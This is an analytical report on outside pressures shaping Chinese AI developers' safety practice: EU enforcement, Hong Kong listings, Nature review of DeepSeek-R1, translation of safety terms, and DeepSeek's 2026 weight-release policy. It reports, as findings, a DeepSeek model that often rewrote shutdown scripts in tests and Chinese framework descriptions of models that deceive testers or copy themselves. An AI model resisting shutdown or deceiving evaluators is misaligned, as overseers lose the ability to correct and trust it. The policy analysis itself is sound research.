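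As of September 2026, none of China's nine leading developers was listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Among American companies, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission offers signatories more predictable enforcement and less paperwork, and they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). About 190 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and Lenovo is the only Chinese company that Zhang Ying names among them.

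Zhang Ying argued in August 2026 that Chinese developers face pressure from both Beijing and Europe. If they sign European codes and expand there, Beijing might restrict the export of their best weights. If they stay out, they face higher compliance costs and lose any say in how the rules develop. The argument is weaker now because China's October draft would give open-source releases automatic export licences. The cost of compliance is still a good reason to hesitate, especially for a company that would first have to build a safety team.

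### What the Commission can do and whom it has asked

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had only 36 people. The Commission can also restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Northlake, the invented start-up, had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

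The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

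Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, but she didn't name them. She added that the Commission hadn't written to everyone because it was already in close contact with some providers. Chinese developers could be among the recipients, particularly of the copyright questions, but no one has publicly confirmed this. Uuk reports that the later questions about safety incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

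It isn't publicly known whether any of the nine companies has appointed a representative for the AI Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers that need a representative to have appointed one. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe, so he has direct knowledge of these requests but also an interest in persuading companies that they need a representative.

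Officials can test open-weight models without the developer's help. In October, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reported that the EU was testing Chinese models to learn what they could and could not do. The tests were part of a plan to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they may be unrelated to enforcement.

A recall would do little about weights people have already downloaded. The Commission has more leverage over hosted services and business customers. Zhang Ying notes that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Such a customer could refuse to use a model without proper safety documents, and Alibaba would lose income immediately. DeepSeek, which gives its weights away and has less business in Europe, would find it easier to ignore the Commission. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek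 about its chatbot in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

A developer can also exclude the EU from its licence, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties. The exclusion protects the developer from the law but makes its model much less attractive to a company like Siemens.

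### Listing in Hong Kong

Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai raised $552 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to Stockopedia. Its second share sale, in July, was partly to pay for research and development, as The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reported.

A company listing in Hong Kong has to publish a prospectus describing the risks that matter to investors, and its directors can be liable for false or misleading statements. This liability encourages companies to warn about everything and promise little, which limits how much a prospectus reveals about safety. Northlake could write that criminals might misuse its models and damage its reputation, which would be true whether or not it had ever tested a model for biological risks. But a claim that it tests every model could make its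 directors liable if someone skipped a test.

Z.ai's prospectus pointed to the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations, according to The Biggish, a small news site. MiniMax's had to address a copyright lawsuit from Disney and other film studios. Both are legal risks whose cost investors can roughly estimate. In its October 2026 notice to the exchange about registering unreleased models under the new export rules, MiniMax likewise told shareholders that it was dealing with a legal requirement for doing business abroad, but not whether the models were safe.

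Investors don't seem to have publicly asked Z.ai or MiniMax for more on safety. In a July 2026 comparison of four developers, the broker KGI (2026) listed AI safety among Anthropic's strengths, but its profiles of Z.ai and MiniMax discussed their customers, products and overseas plans without mentioning safety. Stockopedia worried about losses, price wars and immature business models. No accident has yet cost a Chinese developer much money, so the share price gives large shareholders little reason to ask about safety, though they may do so in private meetings.

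An accident could change this quickly. A listed company must promptly disclose information likely to move its share price, so Z.ai would probably have to tell the market if a regulator suspended its main product because of a safety failure. It would not have to publish a worrying test result that didn't affect its sales. Z.ai's stock market listing has probably helped its safety work more by funding it than by exposing it to scrutiny.

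### The Nature review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that had no section on safety tests. The next month it submitted a paper on the model to Nature, which published it in September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

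The referees pointed out, among other problems, that the manuscript lacked information about safety tests, such as how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. In response, the team described its training data more fully, toned down language that made the model sound human, and added details about safety. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that a system's risks are hard to judge if developers don't share this information.

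The published supplement has a safety report of about ten pages. The DeepSeek-AI team describes the filter on its own service, which checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If the filter finds a match, it sends the conversation and a list of safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. The team then tested R1 with and without this filter on six public benchmarks and on its own set of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. The table gives the results on DeepSeek's own questions.

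| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers, but people who download R1 don't get the filter. On HarmBench, a public benchmark, R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. The team blamed R1's weak performance on HarmBench on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. It also wrote that R1 did "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, but that holds only with the filter, which cut unsafe answers in this category from 28.9% to 6.6%.

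The timing suggests that the review prompted at least part of this work. The team took some of its comparison scores from a public website in April 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February. DeepSeek had released R1 and submitted the paper by then, so these comparisons can't have informed its decision to release the model. But it may have run some of the tests on R1 earlier without publishing the results.

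The tests covered harmful content far better than severe risks. Only one of the 28 subjects was cybercrime, with 20 questions in each language, and none was loss of control. Testing whether R1 refuses a question does not measure how much it could help a capable attacker. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that retraining could weaken a public model's protections, but its safety report has no section measuring this, although the referees asked about it. A later critique in another journal, discussed in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also criticized the paper's limited safety evaluations.

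DeepSeek did publish the full instructions for the second stage of the filter in the supplement. Companies that download the weights can use them to add their own guardrails, and the team recommends that anyone running R1 as a service build a similar system.

Fang Liang, quoted by tech360.tv, hoped the review would encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety, as long as they want to publish in leading journals. Inferential Gap found little sign of this in the launch material it checked eight months later. Most models are never submitted to a journal, and reviewing one can take longer than developing the next.

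### Demands, penalties and results

| | EU AI Act | Hong Kong listing | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer has to provide | For systemic-risk models: tests, safeguards, incident reports and protection against theft | Information that matters to investors | Enough detail for referees to judge the paper |
| When | Before release and afterwards | At listing, then regularly and after major events | Before publication, which may be long after release |
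| Cost of refusing | Fines and loss of the European market | No listing, or penalties for misleading investors; usually none for leaving out safety tests | No paper in that journal |
| Known result in China | No confirmed change | Disclosure of legal and business risks | A safety report on R1 and published filter instructions |

Of these routes, review at Nature is the most likely to have changed what a Chinese developer disclosed, even though the journal had the weakest penalty. DeepSeek wanted its paper published, the referees asked for specific information, and the journal could delay publication until it was satisfied. But by then R1 had been online for months, so the review could not have affected its release.

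The EU could have a much larger effect because its requirements apply before release and include a duty to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders might have trouble seeing that effect, though. Under the Code, signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. If Alibaba tested a Qwen model to satisfy the AI Office and delayed its European launch, the public might see only a later release date.

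## Language and translation

Some information about Chinese developers' safety practice is public, but foreigners miss it because it is in Chinese, and people in China miss foreign criticism for similar reasons. There are four barriers:

1. Chinese companies publish some safety information only in Chinese, where few Western critics look.
2. Western criticism appears mostly in English, on websites that Chinese engineers and officials seldom use.
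3. Important words do not match. The Chinese *anquan* means both safety and security, and *shikong*, the usual word for loss of control, covers several different dangers.
4. Machine translation can make a page readable, but someone has to find the page first and know how much weight it carries.

Suppose a researcher in London finds that a model from Northlake, an invented Chinese start-up, will write working malware. She looks for a safety policy on Northlake's English website, finds none and posts an angry thread on X. Northlake's engineers read English papers every day and would have understood the thread, but they never see it because China blocks X. Northlake had already described its safety tests on WeChat, where many Chinese companies post announcements. A colleague sends her the link, but her browser translates the heading as "security testing" instead of "safety testing", so she assumes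 the page is about protecting servers from hackers and stops reading. Better translation software would have corrected the heading, but she would still have looked for the policy on the wrong site and posted her thread where the engineers didn't see it.

### Who reads whom

Language is a smaller obstacle for Chinese readers than for Western ones. There seem to be no good surveys of what staff at Chinese developers read, so the evidence comes mainly from footnotes and individual cases. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding looked at CAICT's sources, which included a working paper on jailbreaks from a German research centre, Stanford's AI Index and an international list of the ten most critical weaknesses in language models. Tencent's research institute had highlighted the same list. Ding concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very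 plugged into" global AI governance. A footnote doesn't prove that a foreign source changed anyone's tests, but some researchers also use foreign tools, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has done with British testing software.

Chinese researchers also write in English. DeepSeek's team has published in *Nature*, and people from Tencent and MiniMax contributed with foreign scholars to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University wrote *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026) to persuade Chinese engineers to change how they use a Chinese word, but included a complete English version for international readers. Western critics of DeepSeek or Moonshot rarely seem to provide Chinese versions of their work.

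Chinese developers' researchers can read foreign safety findings in the original, so language is a poor excuse for ignoring them. Language is a more serious problem for foreign critics, who may not know that a Chinese disclosure exists. This could affect even the SemiAnalysis count if the analysts searched mainly in English. Language may also be a barrier for Chinese officials, though a smaller one. A provincial official who reviews chatbots probably reads less English than a developer's researchers, so a foreign finding is more likely to reach that official once a Chinese institute has summarised it.

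### One word for safety and security

English-speaking engineers often distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. In a simple version that Zhao borrows from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist is unsafe, while one that a hacker can take over is insecure and probably unsafe as well.

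Chinese normally uses *anquan* (安全) for both "safety" and "security". In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. The two names would be the same in an ordinary Chinese translation.

Translators can render the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both, and their choice affects what English readers think a text is about. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper, a passage that mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk is about AI's "security issues". Most English speakers would now call that subject AI safety. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its governance framework. CAICT's official English version of the revised industry pledge of July 2025 is inconsistent, using "security and safety" in the title, "safety" in a line on evaluating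 large models, and "security" in the commitments on data and infrastructure.

The ambiguity can also affect what companies do. The pledge's first commitment is to name someone responsible for *anquan*. A company could name its head of cybersecurity, whose job is to keep hackers out, and never have anyone test whether its models could help someone make a weapon.

Zhao gives an example of how the word *anquan* can mislead a safety review. A carmaker argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified in its self-driving system. But an attacker could bypass the check on software updates and change a setting that the car relies on to recognise objects. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may examine only the list of hazards and never ask for evidence that the updates are protected.

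Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word for protecting people and premises, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would explain the new term on first use. Zhao concedes that established usage is the strongest objection, because the old terms are in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. Regulators are unlikely to adopt *anbao* soon. Zhao also points out that Chinese researchers understand the difference and lack only a short, stable way to write it. Foreigners should not conclude from the shared word that Chinese engineers confuse the two ideas.

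### What can go out of control

*Shikong* (失控) means losing control or getting out of control. Chinese experts have no established definition of it for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual paper from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that holds Track 2 talks with the Brookings Institution. The phrases below come from TC260's frameworks, except the one on agents' behaviour, which comes from a 2025 white paper.

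| Chinese phrase | English version | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Terrorists use AI to learn how to make such weapons |
| 行为失控 | "Behavioral loss of control" | An AI agent departs from its intended course, with unpredictable physical results |
| 单体失控 | A single unit going out of control (literal translation) | One robot or vehicle in a group malfunctions |
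| 脱离人类控制 (no *shikong*) | "Loss of human control" | A future AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control |

The phrase on weapons is from version 2.0 of TC260's framework, and the official English translates it literally. TC260 explains in the same passage that models learn the basic science of these weapons from their training data, and that extremists could then extract it. English-speaking researchers would call this misuse, but a reader who knows "loss of control" from Western AI safety debates could easily think the phrase refers to an AI system seizing missiles. "Uncontrolled spread of weapons knowledge and capabilities" would be a clearer translation.

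The official English causes the opposite problem in the last row. It uses the familiar phrase, but the Chinese literally means "breaking away from human control" and doesn't contain *shikong*. Someone who searched the Chinese text for *shikong* to gauge TC260's concern about AI escaping control would find the passage about terrorists and miss this heading. Counting keywords in either language is therefore a poor way to measure official concern.

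American and Chinese experts have tried to prevent such misunderstandings by writing parallel glossaries. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). But their definitions of loss of control still differ. The American definition, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), is that people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese definition, by the military law scholar Li Qiang, also covers a system that doesn't operate as people intended, even if they can still stop it.

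Suppose Northlake's coding agent deletes a customer's files by mistake and an engineer stops it within a minute. This is a loss of control under Li's definition but not under the American one. Neither definition is official, but if the two governments set up their AI incident channel without defining "loss of control", Chinese officials might report many ordinary faults and wonder why the Americans reported so few.

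### Whether shared words hide different aims

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that "AI safety" in China primarily means the Party's political security. Colville cites a set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the CAC's standard for generative AI. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public artwork as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". A foreigner who takes "terrorism" on a Chinese list of AI risks to mean only bombs and viruses would therefore misunderstand part of the list. Colville adds that some Western accounts count AI-assisted control of information by authoritarian governments as a catastrophic risk in itself. Making a model safer by Chinese standards could therefore make it more dangerous according to those accounts.

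The ambiguity of *anquan* arguably matters less now that Chinese officials describe severe risks in detail. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. Sheehan and Singer point out that it also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Neither measure would help much in censoring a chatbot. Sheehan and Singer also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who told Chinese readers that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. A year later, in version 3.0, TC260 described models that deceive their testers.

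Sheehan and Singer think TC260's main audience is domestic, though they take seriously the possibility that it writes such passages for foreigners, since it also publishes each version in English. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week, and version 1.0 had already led to work on Chinese standards. The standards work is the stronger evidence, because making a good impression abroad doesn't require technical standards.

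Colville is still right about priorities. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding AI rules. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in his commentary for the CAC that the framework should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A company that says it works on *anquan* could be working on any of these. Foreigners can find out which by asking what tests it ran.

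### The disputed "second round"

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round" of the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, which made it sound as if DeepSeek had backed away from its earlier promise. A reader commented that the article was "highly misleading" because the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July how they were carrying out the original commitments, and linked to CAICT's website as evidence.

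CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese security news site Secrss reposted, has the full text of the July 2025 version in both languages. The text is a set of seven commitments in the same form as the original six, not a work plan, and in the preamble the members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" them. But CnAISDA's founding members are research institutions, not AI companies, and the announcement doesn't list which companies signed or declined to sign. CAICT adds that it will work with the "signatory companies" (签署企业) on disclosure and testing, which probably means the companies that had signed the original pledge but could include later signatories. Concordia AI reported at the time that five companies had joined the original 17, which include DeepSeek, and that summaries of companies' practices were already online.

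Disclosures existed before the article appeared, and there is no sign that DeepSeek refused to sign anything, so the reader was right about the more important point despite being wrong about the work plan. Elmgren and colleagues were right that CAICT had expanded the commitments, but they should not have treated DeepSeek's absence as significant. They may have mistaken the five new names for a complete list of signatories.

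The revised pledge had been available in English for eleven weeks, so poor Chinese doesn't explain the mistake. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 had printed both versions in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The hard part was working out how the new text related to the signatures on the old one. The official English may have made this harder, because in it the drafters hope to win "the trust of the international community", where the Chinese refers to society's trust. A foreign reader could easily take the English text for a new international pledge with its own signatories.

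### A small number of translators

Much of what English readers know about AI safety in China comes from a few people. Ding produces ChinAI alongside his job as a political scientist, and his readers vote on what he translates. They chose the CAICT report, although he had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. He translated the first half and asked for volunteers to help with a full translation.

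Ding also adds context that translation software would probably miss. He noticed that CAICT's authors had apparently confused ordinary chess with Chinese chess. When they warned that people could set up the hacking tool KawaiiGPT in under five minutes, he pointed readers to an analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive.

Concordia AI's newsletter covers Chinese policy more systematically, but it too depends on a small staff. In early 2025 the staff were busy with the Paris summit and other research, so they covered January to March in a single late issue. During those months, CnAISDA launched and CAICT asked companies for evidence that they were keeping their pledge.

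The Carnegie Endowment's researchers use Chinese documents and fieldwork, and their work is among the most careful in English. But Scott Singer wrote or co-wrote the article on convergence, the study of CnAISDA, the analysis of TC260's framework and the article with the "second round" mistake, so agreement among the four is not independent confirmation. So few people check the Chinese originals that one error can spread widely before anyone notices.

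Chinese institutions also publish official translations themselves. The CAC attaches bilingual versions of TC260's framework to its announcements, as Geopolitechs notes, so anyone can compare the Chinese and English texts. But the institutions decide which documents to translate and how to present them. For example, CnAISDA calls itself an "association" in English, which suggests an organisation with its own staff, but a "research network" in Chinese, which is more accurate.

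Machine translation and machine-written summaries fill some of the gaps, but someone has to check them. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* still has the words "ChatGPT said" above its summary. The summary changes "safety" to "security" in the framework's name and calls the framework "an updated set of rules", although TC260 issued it as voluntary guidance. A reader could conclude from this page that China had adopted binding cybersecurity rules. Literal translation can also hide companies' names from a search. For example, the AGORA archive's text of the industry pledge translates DeepSeek as "DeepQuest".

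Translators could prevent many of these errors by printing the Chinese beside the English for important terms and names, as Tsinghua CISS does. Foreign writers could also check with the company or CAICT before reporting that a company refused to sign something.

### Western safety texts in Chinese

Chinese outlets translate Western safety essays, and some Western organisations also produce their own translations. METR offers a sample safety framework in simplified Chinese as well as English and French. It wrote the framework from an imaginary developer's point of view, drawing mainly on the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An engineer could give the Chinese version to a manager who doesn't read English. METR has released the framework into the public domain, so a Chinese company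 could copy it clause by clause, though it would still have to check the text against the final version of the Code.

Practical texts such as frameworks and tests are probably more likely than criticism to be translated into Chinese and used. Engineers can apply them at work, and CAICT's January 2026 report said the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. CAICT had already pointed companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. A Chinese editor has less reason to translate an article that calls a national champion reckless, and may have political reasons not to.

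The London researcher would therefore have done better to send Northlake a short report in Chinese, with the exact model version, her requests and the code the model produced. She could also have asked a Chinese evaluator to repeat the test and pass on the result. In either case, she should have written that the model helps people make malware, because a warning about *anquan* alone might have gone to the team that protects the servers.

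## What four developers changed in 2026, and which routes can be seen in it

In 2026, four leading Chinese developers changed how they handle dangerous models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Then, on 3 December, DeepSeek published rules on when it would withhold a model's weights. The influences on DeepSeek's policy are the easiest to trace, because anyone who reads Chinese can compare it with the pledges, regulations and frameworks that might have shaped it.

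### DeepSeek's rules for releasing a model

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its internal policy in the Transparency Center on its website. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reprints the opening lines, in which the company says that models have become far more capable and that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones could cause large-scale harm. DeepSeek also promises to keep publishing weights, arguing that open models speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and allow users to keep their data on their own machines.

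DeepSeek assesses its models for four dangers:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, if a model makes them easier to develop, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or a few powerful decision-makers
- loss of control

DeepSeek's examples of loss of control include models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals or seek power, as 赵 reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026). In each area, testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that shows an inclination to deceive people from one that is only able to, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

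DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its open weights separately, so a model offered on its website does not automatically become available to download. Before publishing weights, it has to test the model in all four areas with the service's guardrails switched off. This rule is sensible, but it covers only the outer filters. Press accounts of the policy do not mention testing a copy with its trained refusals removed, which is what a determined misuser would run. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro also lacked this test.

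The test results put a model at one of three levels in each area. DeepSeek sets the levels by comparing the model with the strongest open-weight models and with a "frontier" group of leading models that companies offer only through a controlled service:

- L1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after the usual safety assessment.
- L2: the model equals or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the frontier group. DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to causing an unacceptable outcome.
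- L3: the model equals or beats the frontier group. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin and the company records it internally.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three more conditions that an L2 model must meet. DeepSeek has to apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. For open weights, it has to complete the tests without guardrails and consider releasing the model in stages. Its AI ethics committee also has to approve.

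DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews reports in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) that DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from the teams that manage releases. This should make it harder for product managers to pressure testers. But product and operations staff also sit on the committee, so people with an interest in releasing a model help decide whether it is safe enough.

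If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### A model that is L2 only for cyberattacks

Suppose Northlake, the invented start-up, adopts DeepSeek's rules and wants to publish the weights of a new model, N4. Northlake scores N4 and rival models out of 100 for dangerous ability in each area.

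| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Frontier group | N4 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 66 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 75 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 78 | 61 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 72 | 44 | L1 |

N4's average is below that of the best open-weight models, but an average does not count under these rules. The L2 result for cyberattacks is enough to trigger the stricter process:

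1. Northlake tests N4 with its filters on. They block almost all requests for attack code, so it opens N4 to customers on its own website.
2. It switches the filters off and tests again. N4 now writes working attack code in a third of attempts.
3. Staff carry out a red-line analysis. They consider where people could run the weights (anywhere), who might misuse them (mostly criminals with modest skills) and what N4 would let those people do. They find that it can spot flaws in common software but usually fails to turn one into a complete attack.
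4. Northlake looks for safeguards that will last. Its filters won't, and users can remove trained refusals. It therefore retrains N4 without the examples of attack code, even though this makes the model slightly worse at helping defenders.
5. It gives security firms access for a month, so they can fix the flaws that N4 finds before criminals can download it.
6. The ethics committee reviews the results and decides whether Northlake can publish the weights.

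Now suppose a rival publishes a model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, and Northlake's next model, N5, scores 72. N5 is better at hacking than N4, but it is only L1, so it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. The baseline rises whenever another company publishes a more dangerous model. If the frontier group also improves, a model as capable as today's best closed ones could eventually drop to L2 or even L1.

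Measuring risk this way is reasonable in that Northlake would protect few people by withholding N5 if a criminal can already download the rival's model. But N5 might be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and the rival may never have tested its own model properly. If every developer used the same rule, one careless release would make riskier releases acceptable for all of them. DeepSeek requires its staff to record both how much risk a release adds and how risks accumulate, which could catch this problem. However, the red lines, which do not change with what other developers release, apply only at L2.

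V4 Pro 0813, which Concordia AI assessed in November, is a real example of this weakness. Concordia found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own comparison had agreed, V4 Pro would have been L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could have published the weights without a red-line analysis, even though the model often rewrote shutdown scripts in tests. The usual safety assessment might have caught that behaviour, but it is unclear what result would count as a failure.

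### What DeepSeek keeps to itself

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程, DeepSeek has to use the card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those of outside evaluators) and give its reasons for releasing the model. This is a real commitment, because anyone can check whether a card contains a test result for that version of the model. It would also be new for DeepSeek, which launched R1 without a section on safety tests.

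The card apparently doesn't have to state the model's level in each area, so readers may learn that DeepSeek approved a model but not whether it was L1 or L2. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. If it published an L3 model, outsiders would have to take its word that the margin was large enough.

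The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website a day after it appeared, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). Users had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek dropped the policy, took it down to revise it or had published it too early. Many developers had read it as a sign that DeepSeek would stop releasing open models, so the company may have wanted to reassure them. Officials may also have objected. Until DeepSeek restores the text or confirms that the rules still apply, critics who want to hold it to the policy can point only to a saved copy.

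### Which sources the policy cites and which it resembles

In press accounts, DeepSeek refers to only one outside framework by name, the one by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the other matches are resemblances.

| Part of DeepSeek's policy | Possible source | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line analysis | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, version 2.0 | Explicit citation |
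| Ethics committee with at least seven members | China's rules on science and technology ethics | Close resemblance in name and size |
| Four risk areas and the term "systemic risk" | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Close resemblance |
| No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Seoul commitments, the EU Code or the red-line framework | Resemblance to all three |
| Levels that bring stricter safeguards | OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks | Loose resemblance |
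| Special measures for open weights, and disclosure of risks | AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) commitments | Loose resemblance |

The citation is strong evidence of influence because DeepSeek also adopted some of the framework's method. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek analyses five kinds of red line and judges each by where the model will run, who or what poses the threat and what the model makes possible. The July 2025 version of the framework already asked testers to consider these three things. But DeepSeek didn't adopt as its levels the framework's green, yellow and red zones, which depend on how plausible a catastrophe is. Its levels depend instead on what other companies have released.

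DeepSeek's ethics committee very probably comes from Chinese regulation. Since April 2026, companies working on AI have had to set up ethics committees, and the national rules already required at least seven members. The committee's name includes the official phrase "science and technology ethics". However, the national rules require members from outside the organisation, while DeepSeek says only that it may invite outside experts when necessary. The summary may leave out the outside members, or DeepSeek may not have appointed any.

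Europe's influence is harder to judge. DeepSeek's four areas are the four in the EU Code, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. It also refers to "high-impact dual-use capabilities", and the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities". These matches are too close to be pure coincidence, but the European list may have reached DeepSeek through Concordia AI, a Beijing evaluator, or METR, an American nonprofit. Concordia AI had tested for manipulation and had used "systemic risk" in the title of its assessment a week earlier. METR's sample framework in Chinese draws on a draft of the Code.

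The L1 rule also partly resembles a provision in the Code that lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. But DeepSeek compares its models with any strong open model, whether or not anyone has assessed it.

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy is closer to them than to the AIIA pledge it did sign. The policy has red lines and a duty to hold back a model, both of which the AIIA text lacks. It is weaker than Seoul on one point, because the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop a model if they could not reduce its risk enough, while DeepSeek commits only to not releasing it. The AIIA pledge may have helped in another way. When CAICT asked signatories for evidence in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. This gave DeepSeek's staff good reason to read the frameworks,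 although those companies set their levels mainly by what a model can do, and DeepSeek sets its levels through comparison.

### From a private evaluation to a public policy

DeepSeek was looking at severe risks more than a year before it published the policy. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had quietly evaluated the frontier risks of its models. Chang and Hsiao add in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing of the evaluations were unknown and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. Shanghai AI Laboratory had recently warned about the risk of models copying themselves, based on tests that included two DeepSeek models.

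Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, told the newspaper that a Chinese company might keep such results private because it may struggle to win over regulators and investors if it calls its own model risky. American companies, she said, publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money.

The main events after that were:

- November 2025: Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, warned in public about AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, found this striking from a company that skipped almost every major conference.
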